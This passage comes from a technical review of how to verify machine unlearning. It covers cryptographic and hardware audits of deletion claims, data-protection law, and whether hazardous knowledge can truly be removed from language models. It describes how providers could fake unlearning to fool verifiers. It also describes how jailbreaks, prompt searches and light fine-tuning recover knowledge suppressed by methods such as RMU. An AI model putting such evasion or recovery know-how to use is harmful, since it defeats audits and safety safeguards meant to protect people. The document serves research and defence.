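An auditor with the weights can also use a gradient-based test such as TruVRF, which measures how strongly the deleted examples would change the model if training continued on them. In experiments by Zhou, Zhu and Liu, TruVRF rejected 79.6% of the deceptive submissions when the request was to delete individual examples, but only 15.7% when it was to delete whole classes. A gradient depends partly on the model's final prediction, so manipulating the predictions can affect this test too. TruVRF took 91 seconds for an audit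 that took about four seconds with the representation test.

Comparing the weights directly with those of a retrained model adds little, since the distance between weights is a poor measure of unlearning.

### Statistical evidence and proof

None of these tests overturns the 2021 argument by Thudi and colleagues that a model's weights can't prove unlearning. A test can rule out influence that is of a kind it measures and strong enough for it to detect, but proving removal would require ruling out influence of every kind.

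A positive test result can be strong evidence against a dishonest provider, even though other data might have produced the same model, because that explanation can be extremely improbable. Suppose a user's file contained a randomly chosen 12-digit code, and after the deletion the model produces the code correctly on its first attempt. A model that had never encountered the code would have a one in a trillion chance of doing this. This would practically prove that the code had influenced the model, although the model could have learned it from another copy.

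Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend testing for specially planted examples, watermarking the data, or extracting training text from the model, because each method can have a false-alarm rate that the data's owner can justify. A membership score on an ordinary document has no such rate.

The bounds from Sarmasarkar and colleagues statistically refute claims about algorithms, with a stated error rate of 5%. The 98.9% and 94.9% from Zhou, Zhu and Liu are success rates on one collection of honest and dishonest submissions, and a new kind of deception could lower them. The deception result is firmer because one working example is enough to show that a model can give acceptable answers without having been changed.

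Hayes and colleagues' experiments led them to a conclusion close to that of the 2021 paper. They doubt that one approximate method can give the same guarantee for all models and data, because examples need different amounts of unlearning, and they cite earlier work arguing that guarantees should concern the algorithm. A theorem about an algorithm can cover every possible test, including those not yet invented, but you can't tell from the finished model whether the provider ran that algorithm.

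## Verifying the procedure instead of the model

Thudi and colleagues set two requirements for checking a provider's procedure instead of its model. The verifier has to decide which procedure counts as unlearning and then obtain evidence that the provider ran it.

The choice of procedure matters because an approximate method can leave traces of the data even when it is run faithfully, as *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) points out.

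### An illustrative audit of SISA

In a hypothetical audit, a provider has 600,000 records and uses 20 shards with five slices each. The audit relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. If the provider hashes a record together with a secret random number and hands over the result, it commits to that record without revealing it.

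1. The provider hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and gives this root hash to the verifier. Changing any record would change the root.
2. The verifier replies with a random number, the seed. A published rule uses the seed to assign records to shards and slices, set the starting weights and order the minibatches. The provider can't adapt its data to the assignment, because it committed to the data first.
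3. The provider trains the 20 constituent models and gives the verifier a hash of each of the 100 checkpoints.
4. A user requests the deletion of a record. The provider shows that the record belongs to the committed data, using a chain of 20 hashes that leads to the root, and the published rule places it in slice 4 of shard 7. The provider deletes it, receives a new seed for the minibatch order, repeats the last two training stages and commits to the two new checkpoints.
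5. The verifier receives the shard's remaining records and the checkpoint saved before slice 4, and checks both against the commitments. After confirming that only the requested record is missing, the verifier repeats the two stages and compares the results with the new checkpoints.

If training on one slice's worth of data is one unit of work, each constituent model takes 15 units to train and the verifier's recomputation takes nine, which is 3% of the work of training all 20 models. With exact replay, the comparison needs no tolerance for numerical differences.

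Such a small recomputation is enough only if the starting checkpoint is clean. If the provider had secretly included slice 4 in the earlier stages, a recomputation from the resulting checkpoint would still match. The verifier can detect this by recomputing the whole constituent model from its random starting weights, which takes 5% of the full training work.

The provider could still have trained any of the other 19 models on the deleted record. Recomputing one of them at random would expose a provider that had trained all of them on the whole dataset, but it would find a single contaminated model only about 5% of the time. To be certain, the verifier has to recompute the entire original training once. Later audits take little computation because they start from checkpoints that the verifier has already checked.

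### What the recomputation leaves unproved

A provider could pass this audit and still benefit from the deleted record in several ways:

- Shard 12 may contain a copy of the record. Changing one pixel gives a photograph a completely different hash, so comparing hashes will not find altered copies.
- The provider knows how the old model trained and can look for substitutes. In the earlier model $y=wx$, the example $(-1,-2)$ always has the same gradient as $(1,2)$. If the provider deletes $(1,2)$ and then adds $(-1,-2)$ as the data of a new customer, the verifier will correctly confirm that it trained on the new record.
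- The provider may have kept the old constituent model. Recomputing the new one can't show that no copy of the old one exists.
- The provider may show the new model to the verifier and use the old one to answer the public's queries.

The verifier can reduce the last risk by sending ordinary-looking queries to the public service and comparing the answers with those of the audited models. The audit also reduces privacy, since the verifier sees 30,000 people's records and a constituent model. Weng and colleagues object to auditing SISA by recomputation partly because it exposes the provider's models.

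### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the data it used. The provider rewrites the computation as a long list of equations and proves it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Eisenhofer and colleagues built an unlearning system based on such proofs.

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme, the model provider keeps two lists of hashed records, one for the current training data and one for everything it has deleted. With each model update, the provider proves that it applied the agreed training or unlearning function, that no record is on both lists, and that it has removed nothing from the deletion list. A user who requested a deletion then only needs a chain of hashes showing that the record is on the deletion list. The provider can't add the record back undetected as long as someone checks the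 proof for every later update. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could check these proofs for all users.

They tested very small models on 100 artificial records with ten features each, using three passes through the data. The deletions in the table removed ten of these records from the linear regression:

| Computation | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
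| Training a network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training a network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| Deletion by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deletion by amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Deletion by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

Proving took about five seconds for each of the larger network's 300 training steps. Checking the proof takes far longer than retraining such a tiny network, so at this scale the proof provides privacy but doesn't save work. Another version of the proof system reduced checking to one second, after a one-time setup of about eight minutes, but raised the proving time for the linear regression to about 34 minutes.

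Proofs are fastest for the procedures with the weakest guarantees. A provider free to choose its own procedure would have a reason to pick gradient ascent, and its proof would still be valid. Agreeing on which procedure counts as unlearning therefore matters as much as the proof.

Eisenhofer and colleagues leave open two of the gaps in the SISA audit. A provider could add a deleted record again under a new identifier, perhaps through an invented user, and their system would treat it as new data. The system also doesn't prove which model answers the public's queries.

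### Trusted hardware

Weng and colleagues wanted verification to cover the model that answers queries as well. Their system runs SISA inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents other software can't alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the code that ran and the result, and outsiders can verify the signature through the manufacturer, Intel. The enclave also signs predictions, linking each to the hash of the current model. Since users can't check every prediction, a second enclave can monitor the first and keep a record for users and regulators.

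Training inside a secure enclave is much closer to ordinary computation than a zero-knowledge proof is, so it allows larger models. Weng and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 600 inputs on one shard of 56,073 shopping records and reached 95.14% accuracy. Their records of which data affected which checkpoint took up about 3 megabytes, on top of the roughly 135 megabytes that SISA would need anyway. But a widely used version of the enclave had only about 94 megabytes of memory, so the system had to keep data and checkpoints outside the enclave and check them whenever it loaded them. Large networks train on graphics processors, and Weng and colleagues left extending the guarantee to these as an open problem in 2022.

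The verifier also has to trust the hardware. Weng and colleagues assume that the programs in the enclave have no bugs, and they don't address attacks that steal the enclave's secret keys by observing side effects such as patterns of memory access. A provider that obtained the signing key could sign a statement describing training that never happened.

### Taking the choice of minibatches away from the provider

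According to *zkUnlearner*, neither of these systems stops a provider from choosing minibatches that imitate the deleted data. *zkUnlearner* is designed to prevent this by fixing both the dataset and the order in which the provider uses it.

The provider commits to the dataset once and never changes it. A deletion changes a hidden list of bits, with one bit for each record. For a linear regression, the proved gradient is

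$$\frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i,\qquad \hat N=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for a record that stays and 0 for a deleted one. Each new list is combined with the previous one so that a 0 can never become a 1 again. The provider therefore can't restore a deleted record, and it can't add a substitute after receiving the request.

Numbers from a verifiable random function determine which records go into each minibatch. The provider applies the function to an input using a secret key, and gets a number that looks random and a proof that it is the only correct output for that input and key. With 1,024 records and minibatches of ten, a forger who could choose the records freely could search about $3.3\times10^{23}$ minibatches that omit the deleted record. When the random function determines the records, an epoch has only 103 minibatches to search.

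How much this helps depends on who controls the input and the key. The provider holds the key and can calculate the numbers in advance, so if it could register many keys or vary the input, it could try many sequences and keep the most favourable one. The verifier could prevent this by sending a seed after the provider has committed to its data and key. *zkUnlearner* shows that its method leaves a forger with far fewer options, but doesn't calculate how likely an approximate forgery still is.

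Random minibatches don't help if the dataset already contains a record with nearly the same gradient as the deleted one, because ordinary training will use that record anyway. *zkUnlearner* calls such a record a gradient replica and requires the provider to prove, for every record in a minibatch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. This test could raise many false alarms late in training, when most gradients are close to zero and therefore close to each other.

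It is also unclear what to do with a replica, a question *zkUnlearner* leaves open. Removing it may violate the rights of the person who supplied it, and someone could get a rival's data removed by submitting similar data and then requesting deletion.

The tested models were again tiny. Proving one training step with a minibatch of 50 took 0.37 seconds for a linear regression with four features and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Checking took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes long. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 600 steps of the small network would take about nine minutes. The method also works with SISA, where the provider would only have to prove that it retrained the affected constituent models.

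### Proofs of training for larger models

Since these systems appeared, research on proofs of training has advanced mostly by proving something other than a complete training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving the 23,852 steps of the OLMo training stage one after another would take about 248 days, and each of those steps involves far more computation than a VGG-11 step.

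*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a provider can fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run. This gives the verifier less to check, but the provider still has to prove every step. The paper calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because efficient methods change only a small added component and leave the large base model fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a proof system for LoRA, one such method. A provider could use it to show that it had repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set, but anything the base model had learned from the same records would remain.

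In Liang and colleagues' method, the provider commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. The provider does not have to prove how the model was trained. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times leave out some parts of a complete proof.

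The auditor can use this to measure the loss on a deleted document, which makes it a trustworthy version of the membership tests described earlier. As with those tests, a normal result doesn't prove removal. The provider commits to the model first, which is meant to stop it from adapting the model to the auditor's text. This gives little protection for unlearning, because the provider knows the forget set from the deletion request and can raise the loss on those documents before it commits.

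Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, give a way to prove that an unlearning procedure was carried out, using a procedure that involves no further training. They consider a company whose model runs on customers' phones, where each phone has adapted the model to private data. The company wants proof that every phone has unlearned certain data, so the phone is the prover. The company names the weights to set to zero, and the phone adjusts the others by a fixed formula to recover accuracy. For an image model, the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory. The procedure uses no random minibatches, so it can't be forged by manipulating them. But the proof shows only that the phone made the prescribed changes. Maheri and colleagues could determine only by experiment whether setting those weights to zero removes the data's influence.

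*Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses unlearning claims more directly, with a system designed to prove that a provider did not use a file. Most systems that trace training data can show only that a provider did use one. The proof would still cover only that file, and a model can learn much the same thing from a paraphrase.

### Controlling where the data comes from

*ZKBoost* (2026), which develops proofs of training for models built from decision trees, states that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed procedure yields the model. A forger who has found good substitutes also knows such a dataset, so Thudi and colleagues suggested restricting where the data may come from as well as verifying the computation.

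They left open which restrictions would be enough, but later systems suggest partial answers. The provider could commit to its data before anyone requests a deletion and retrain only on what remains, as in *zkUnlearner*. It would then have to plant its substitutes before knowing which records people would delete. However, a service that keeps collecting data can't freeze its dataset forever. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention a public log of all added records, which would let an auditor compare new records with deleted ones. They point out that an honest user may have the same or similar data, so a match would justify investigating but wouldn't prove cheating.

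An auditor could also search the committed data for copies. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request any function of the committed data, and the provider proves that it calculated the answer correctly. They could request a search for near-duplicates of a deleted photograph, which would address a gap in the SISA audit without showing them anyone else's photographs.

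These measures work best when identifiable people supply the data and can sign their records. Text collected from the web is usually unsigned, so the provider can prove that it trained on a committed file, but not that the file is a genuine web page rather than a substitute it wrote.

Thudi and colleagues expected verifying training to be too expensive for ordinary users, and suggested that a regulator could bear the cost for them. A regulator may also be able to inspect data directly, and could then do the recomputation in the SISA audit without a zero-knowledge proof.

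### What the law asks a provider to show

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, for example when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. It doesn't mention trained models or prescribe a technical test. Article 5 puts the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. Regulators can demand access to its data and equipment. A company could therefore offer the records of a SISA audit as evidence, but Article 17 doesn't require that form of proof.

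Whether erasure has to extend to a model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data regulators, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The board expects developers to document how they designed the model and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

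Exact unlearning is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard. A model can satisfy it while a deleted record still slightly influences the weights, provided nobody can extract personal data. A provider can also retrain perfectly without one person's record and still fail because the new model reveals other people's data. The board's standard relies heavily on tests of the finished model, where a negative result may be weak evidence. For serious violations, the opinion allows regulators to order deletion of the training data or the model itself, if proportionate.

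In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring developers to remove any sensitive data, such as health information, that they discover in a model. If removal required disproportionate effort, developers could instead prevent the model from revealing the data, without proving that the data no longer influenced the model.

The US Federal Trade Commission has instead ordered companies to delete whole models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, covered all models and algorithms it had developed even partly with users' photographs. Similar orders followed against WW International in 2022, over an app that collected children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition. Each order binds only the company it names and responds to alleged violations, not to an ordinary deletion request. Weng and colleagues write that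 the commission and Britain's data regulator require companies to retrain or delete a model to comply with such a request, which is too broad a claim about the commission.

If a company deletes a whole model, there is no need to measure how much influence the data still has on it, but the company could still have kept a copy. The order against Everalbum required the company to delete the models within 90 days and confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

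## What a claim of removed hazardous knowledge must show

Someone who asks for deletion under data-protection law gives the provider something definite to look for. A provider that wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks, has no such list of records. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe the target as any information that could lead to forbidden output, whichever documents the model learned it from. A provider that says it has "unlearned" such information could be making any of four claims:

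- Certain documents had no influence on the model.
- The model does not state certain facts.
- Nobody can recover those facts from the model's weights.
- The model cannot help anyone carry out a certain harmful task.

Exact unlearning establishes only the claim about documents. Safety depends mostly on the claim about the harmful task, which is the hardest to support.

### Facts with many sources, and facts that follow from others

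Many web pages mention that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A provider could retrain a model without one encyclopaedia's article on the organization and prove that the article had no influence, but the new model would still output 1948 when asked for the founding year.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images include people's own photographs of the character.

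A model can also keep a fact without stating it. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who gets round the refusal can obtain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal by the weights alone. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact if

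$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, so the unlearned weights must reveal nothing about the answer. If the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would have the same distribution. This condition concerns the fact itself, so a provider that has exactly unlearned one article out of many has not met it.

Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to facts that nobody could practically guess from other information, but many hazardous facts can be inferred from other facts. If a model knows that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, it can work out that Ana is Carla's grandmother, even if the provider has removed that fact. The provider would also have to remove one of the two facts about parents. If a fact follows from any of four separate pairs of other facts, the provider has to remove at least four more facts, one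 from each pair, and there are 16 ways to choose them.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with 55 facts about family relationships, using four unlearning methods on four language models. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten. No method removed at least 80% of the facts that had to go while keeping at least 80% accuracy on the rest, and accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on unrelated biographical facts. The researchers could work out which facts to remove because family relationships follow a few fixed rules, but nobody has a similar set of rules for biology or computer security.

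Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard this as a basic limit on what unlearning can do for safety. They consider the effect of particular training examples easiest to remove, followed by knowledge spread over many examples, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally capabilities. Capabilities are hardest because a model can build them out of harmless parts, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about chemistry. A high-school course covers enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but a provider that removed all of that material would remove far too much.

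Whether a model can help also depends on the user. Someone who already has most of the information may need only one more detail, which could be harmless by itself. A claim that a model cannot help with a task must therefore specify what the user already knows and can do. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that one criterion in OpenAI's safety framework was whether a model meaningfully helps someone with basic training in the field.

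### What carries over from the auditability argument

Forging a training log has little bearing on claims about knowledge, because the log only records which data the provider used. Suppose a provider replaces a virology paper in its log with another text that produces nearly the same update. This makes the log false without changing the model. A verifier can still test whether the model answers virology questions, and needs neither the log nor a retrained model for comparison.

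An accurate log of retraining without certain papers is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge is gone, because the model may have learned it from the remaining data. Deeb and Roger similarly reject membership inference as a safety test because the danger comes from what the model knows, regardless of which texts it learned from.

It is hard to prove that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because a wrong answer shows only that one prompt failed. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail, a verifier can be 95% confident that such prompts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. Someone who sent 10,000 of them could still expect up to about 30 useful answers, and a determined attacker would choose prompts more likely to work than random ones.

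The method also matters, because two models can give the same answers but differ in what someone could later get out of them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with language models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

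When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the model it imitated. Before the Korean training, a verifier who only compared answers could not have told these models apart. Knowing whether the provider had started from random weights or from the old model would have been enough to identify the one that learned Korean faster.

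In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues propose looking for leftover knowledge directly in the weights, by locating vectors that encode a particular concept and checking whether unlearning changes them. An unchanged vector is good evidence that the provider only suppressed the concept, but a changed vector is weaker evidence of removal, since the model may store the same knowledge elsewhere.

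### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov et al. and Bogen et al. both argue that even exact unlearning would not stop a model from producing unwanted content. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both of those papers, as well as the SISA and auditability papers.

Shumailov and colleagues base their argument on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up new tasks and concepts from a prompt. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $x$ a request that depends on the removed knowledge. "Ununlearning" happens when a user finds some additional text $c$ for which

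$$\hat M(c+x)\approx M(x)$$

One example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the provider removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the provider would have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would then lose its concept of a zebra.

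No unlearning method can remove the concept more thoroughly than never training on it, and a model that never trained on it would respond to the user's definition in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, because the harm in a request can depend on its context.

The user's part looks easy in the tiger example because the missing definition fits in one sentence. To supply a body of expert knowledge, the user would have to find documents and recognise which of them matter. A user who can already do that gains less from the model, so removing the knowledge would still have made the task harder. The argument is strongest when the missing piece is short and easy to find, or when the model can search for it. Shumailov and colleagues count documents that a model can retrieve as part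 of its knowledge, and a model with web access might look up what the provider had removed without the user's help. Testing an unlearned model without its search tools could therefore underestimate what it can do in ordinary use.

Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. This makes sense, because someone who pastes a deleted record into a prompt must already have it, and the provider has still stopped training on it.

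### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues developed it with experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry for over $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

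Publishing truly dangerous information would help attackers, so the public questions cover knowledge that comes before it, resembles it or forms a part of it. To check whether these questions are an adequate substitute, Li and colleagues tested models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

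One version of the paper tests a method called CUT. It fine-tunes a model so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally, move towards those of a novice when the text is hazardous and stay close to their old values otherwise. MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, measured what the models kept:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
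| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The overall MMLU score changed little, but scores fell more in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. CUT preserved the models' knowledge of college biology and computer science but removed much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

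The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at a 2024 conference uses RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction. Its loss has roughly the form

$$\lVert h_w(x_h)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_w(x_o)-h_{w_0}(x_o)\rVert^2$$

where $x_h$ is hazardous text, $x_o$ is ordinary text, $h_w$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer and $w_0$ for the original weights. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect everything else.

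Training can make this loss small by scrambling the activations whenever a text looks hazardous, without removing any facts. RMU seems to work mostly this way. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that RMU fills the activations with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Clearing the junk restored much of the model's knowledge but not all, so RMU also had some deeper effect.

Li and colleagues had offered two pieces of evidence that CUT did more than suppress the model's answers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers off the model's activations. The probes did little better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the search covered only one question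 from each of two subjects. According to Deeb and Roger, linear probes are too weak to detect information that is in the weights, since they also fail on RMU models that people have jailbroken.

A low WMDP score doesn't show that anyone has changed the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs. The method reduced Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing any weights, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That is reasonable for an unmodified model, but much less so for one whose developer has tried to lower the score. They also point out that a high score doesn't prove a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine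 its knowledge into a working plan.

Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions cannot capture exchanges in which a user supplies missing information. WMDP therefore tests whether a model picks out certain facts, and provides little evidence of whether it could help with a harmful task.

### How much knowledge returns after retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous capabilities. Another attack brought the WMDP biology score back to 64.7% without changing the weights, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues found that training on public medical articles could make an unlearned model give harmful answers again.

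Such results do not always show that the knowledge had survived. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. For example, if the medical articles used in a test contain part of the answer, the model may have learned that part from them. The objection is much weaker when a model recovers the knowledge after training on ten unrelated examples, because they can't teach it much biology.

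Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to distinguish recovery from new learning. They used sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. After unlearning a whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had only blocked answers on the topic, retraining should restore the model's answers about the 157 facts too. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining should not help with those 157, because the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another.

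The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Meta's language model Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, and training on wrong answers. All three failed for facts that the model had learned in its original training. After the retraining, unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other questions reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the 157 test facts. Even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the retraining still recovered most of the historical dates.

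The 88% figure slightly overstates how much survived, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned one would score 61.6%. Subtracting 25 points from each leaves 45 and 36.6 points, so about 81% of the knowledge above guessing would have returned.

Facts that the researchers had added were easier to remove. They fine-tuned the model on invented people's years of birth, then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of this information recoverable, but with the other two methods the unlearned model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy after retraining. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these methods may have removed nearly everything. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that the unlearned information had seemed recoverable until a reviewer's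 comment led the researchers to fix an early version of the dataset, which gave some names two different birthdays.

Invented facts are convenient for testing unlearning methods because a researcher knows exactly where the model learned them. But removing them successfully is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge, which a model usually picks up from many sources during its original training.

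Deeb and Roger don't claim that their test can prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure a general skill such as programming.

For a model with public weights, the difference between recovering knowledge and reteaching it matters less to safety than to the theory of unlearning. The provider has failed in either case if training on a little harmless text makes the model dangerous again. Unlearning provides some protection if an attacker must first collect the hazardous information to teach it to the model.

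### Moving the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues turned their experiment with imitation into an unlearning method. The provider first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method such as RMU, then trains a network with random initial weights to imitate the suppressed model's outputs (distillation). The new network learns what the outputs convey but does not inherit the weights that held the suppressed knowledge. In their tests, it relearned that knowledge much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

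Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, while at $\alpha=1$ none of the old weights remain. More damage made the knowledge harder to relearn but required more distillation to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. The provider also had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

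Those figures come from the small English and Korean models and from similar ones that learned arithmetic. Korean text is easy to tell from English, whereas virology shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with the rest of biology. Lee and colleagues also tested their method on WMDP, using Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, it made both biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn in seven kinds of attack. MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

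Distillation also can't remove what a model is able to deduce. If the suppressed model still explains ordinary chemistry well, the model distilled from it will learn ordinary chemistry, along with whatever can be deduced from it.

### Unlearning behind a provider's service

Most of the recovery methods above require access to the weights. People who can reach a model only through a provider's website or API can't freely retrain it or alter its activations, and Li and colleagues consider this the most promising setting for unlearning. If a user got past the model's refusals, the model would still lack the knowledge, or at least be unable to produce it easily. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model could apply unlearning again to each customized version before deploying it.

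How well this works depends on the method. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight methods on three families of models. RMU withstood simple changes to the prompt, but one such change brought accuracy back to 57.3% for another method, ELM. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated search for prompts against models that had unlearned WMDP biology. The search succeeded 93% and 85% of the time against two weak methods and 31% of the time against the strongest, where a brute-force search reached 24%. Deeb and Roger also cite work in which hand-written prompts defeated RMU, even though it had resisted many automated attacks.

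An imperfect unlearning method can still be useful as one of several safeguards. Suppose refusals fail for one dangerous request in 50, and the unlearned model would answer one in five if it didn't refuse. Together they would let through one request in 250. This assumes the failures are unrelated, which is optimistic, because a prompt that gets round a refusal may also draw out suppressed knowledge. A provider can add filters, but a filter has to recognise hazardous content to block it. Bogen and colleagues point out that the complete system may therefore still contain the information after the provider has removed it from the model.

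Unlearning can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. Barez and colleagues warn that a model with less knowledge of security vulnerabilities may be worse at avoiding them in the code it writes. With some methods, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, harmless questions also get worse answers if they contain words from the unlearned texts. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the general public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. This protects defensive work, but the provider still has a model with all the hazardous knowledge and must guard its weights and the list of approved users.

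A provider that has not published its model's weights could reasonably claim that testers with a stated level of skill, using the public service for a stated time, failed to get useful help with a task. An outside verifier could repeat the test with other people, giving them the search tools that ordinary users have. If the provider later publishes the weights, the result no longer covers all the ways people can use the model, and the provider would need to report how much of the removed knowledge returns when someone retrains it.

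## Keeping data out or separable during training

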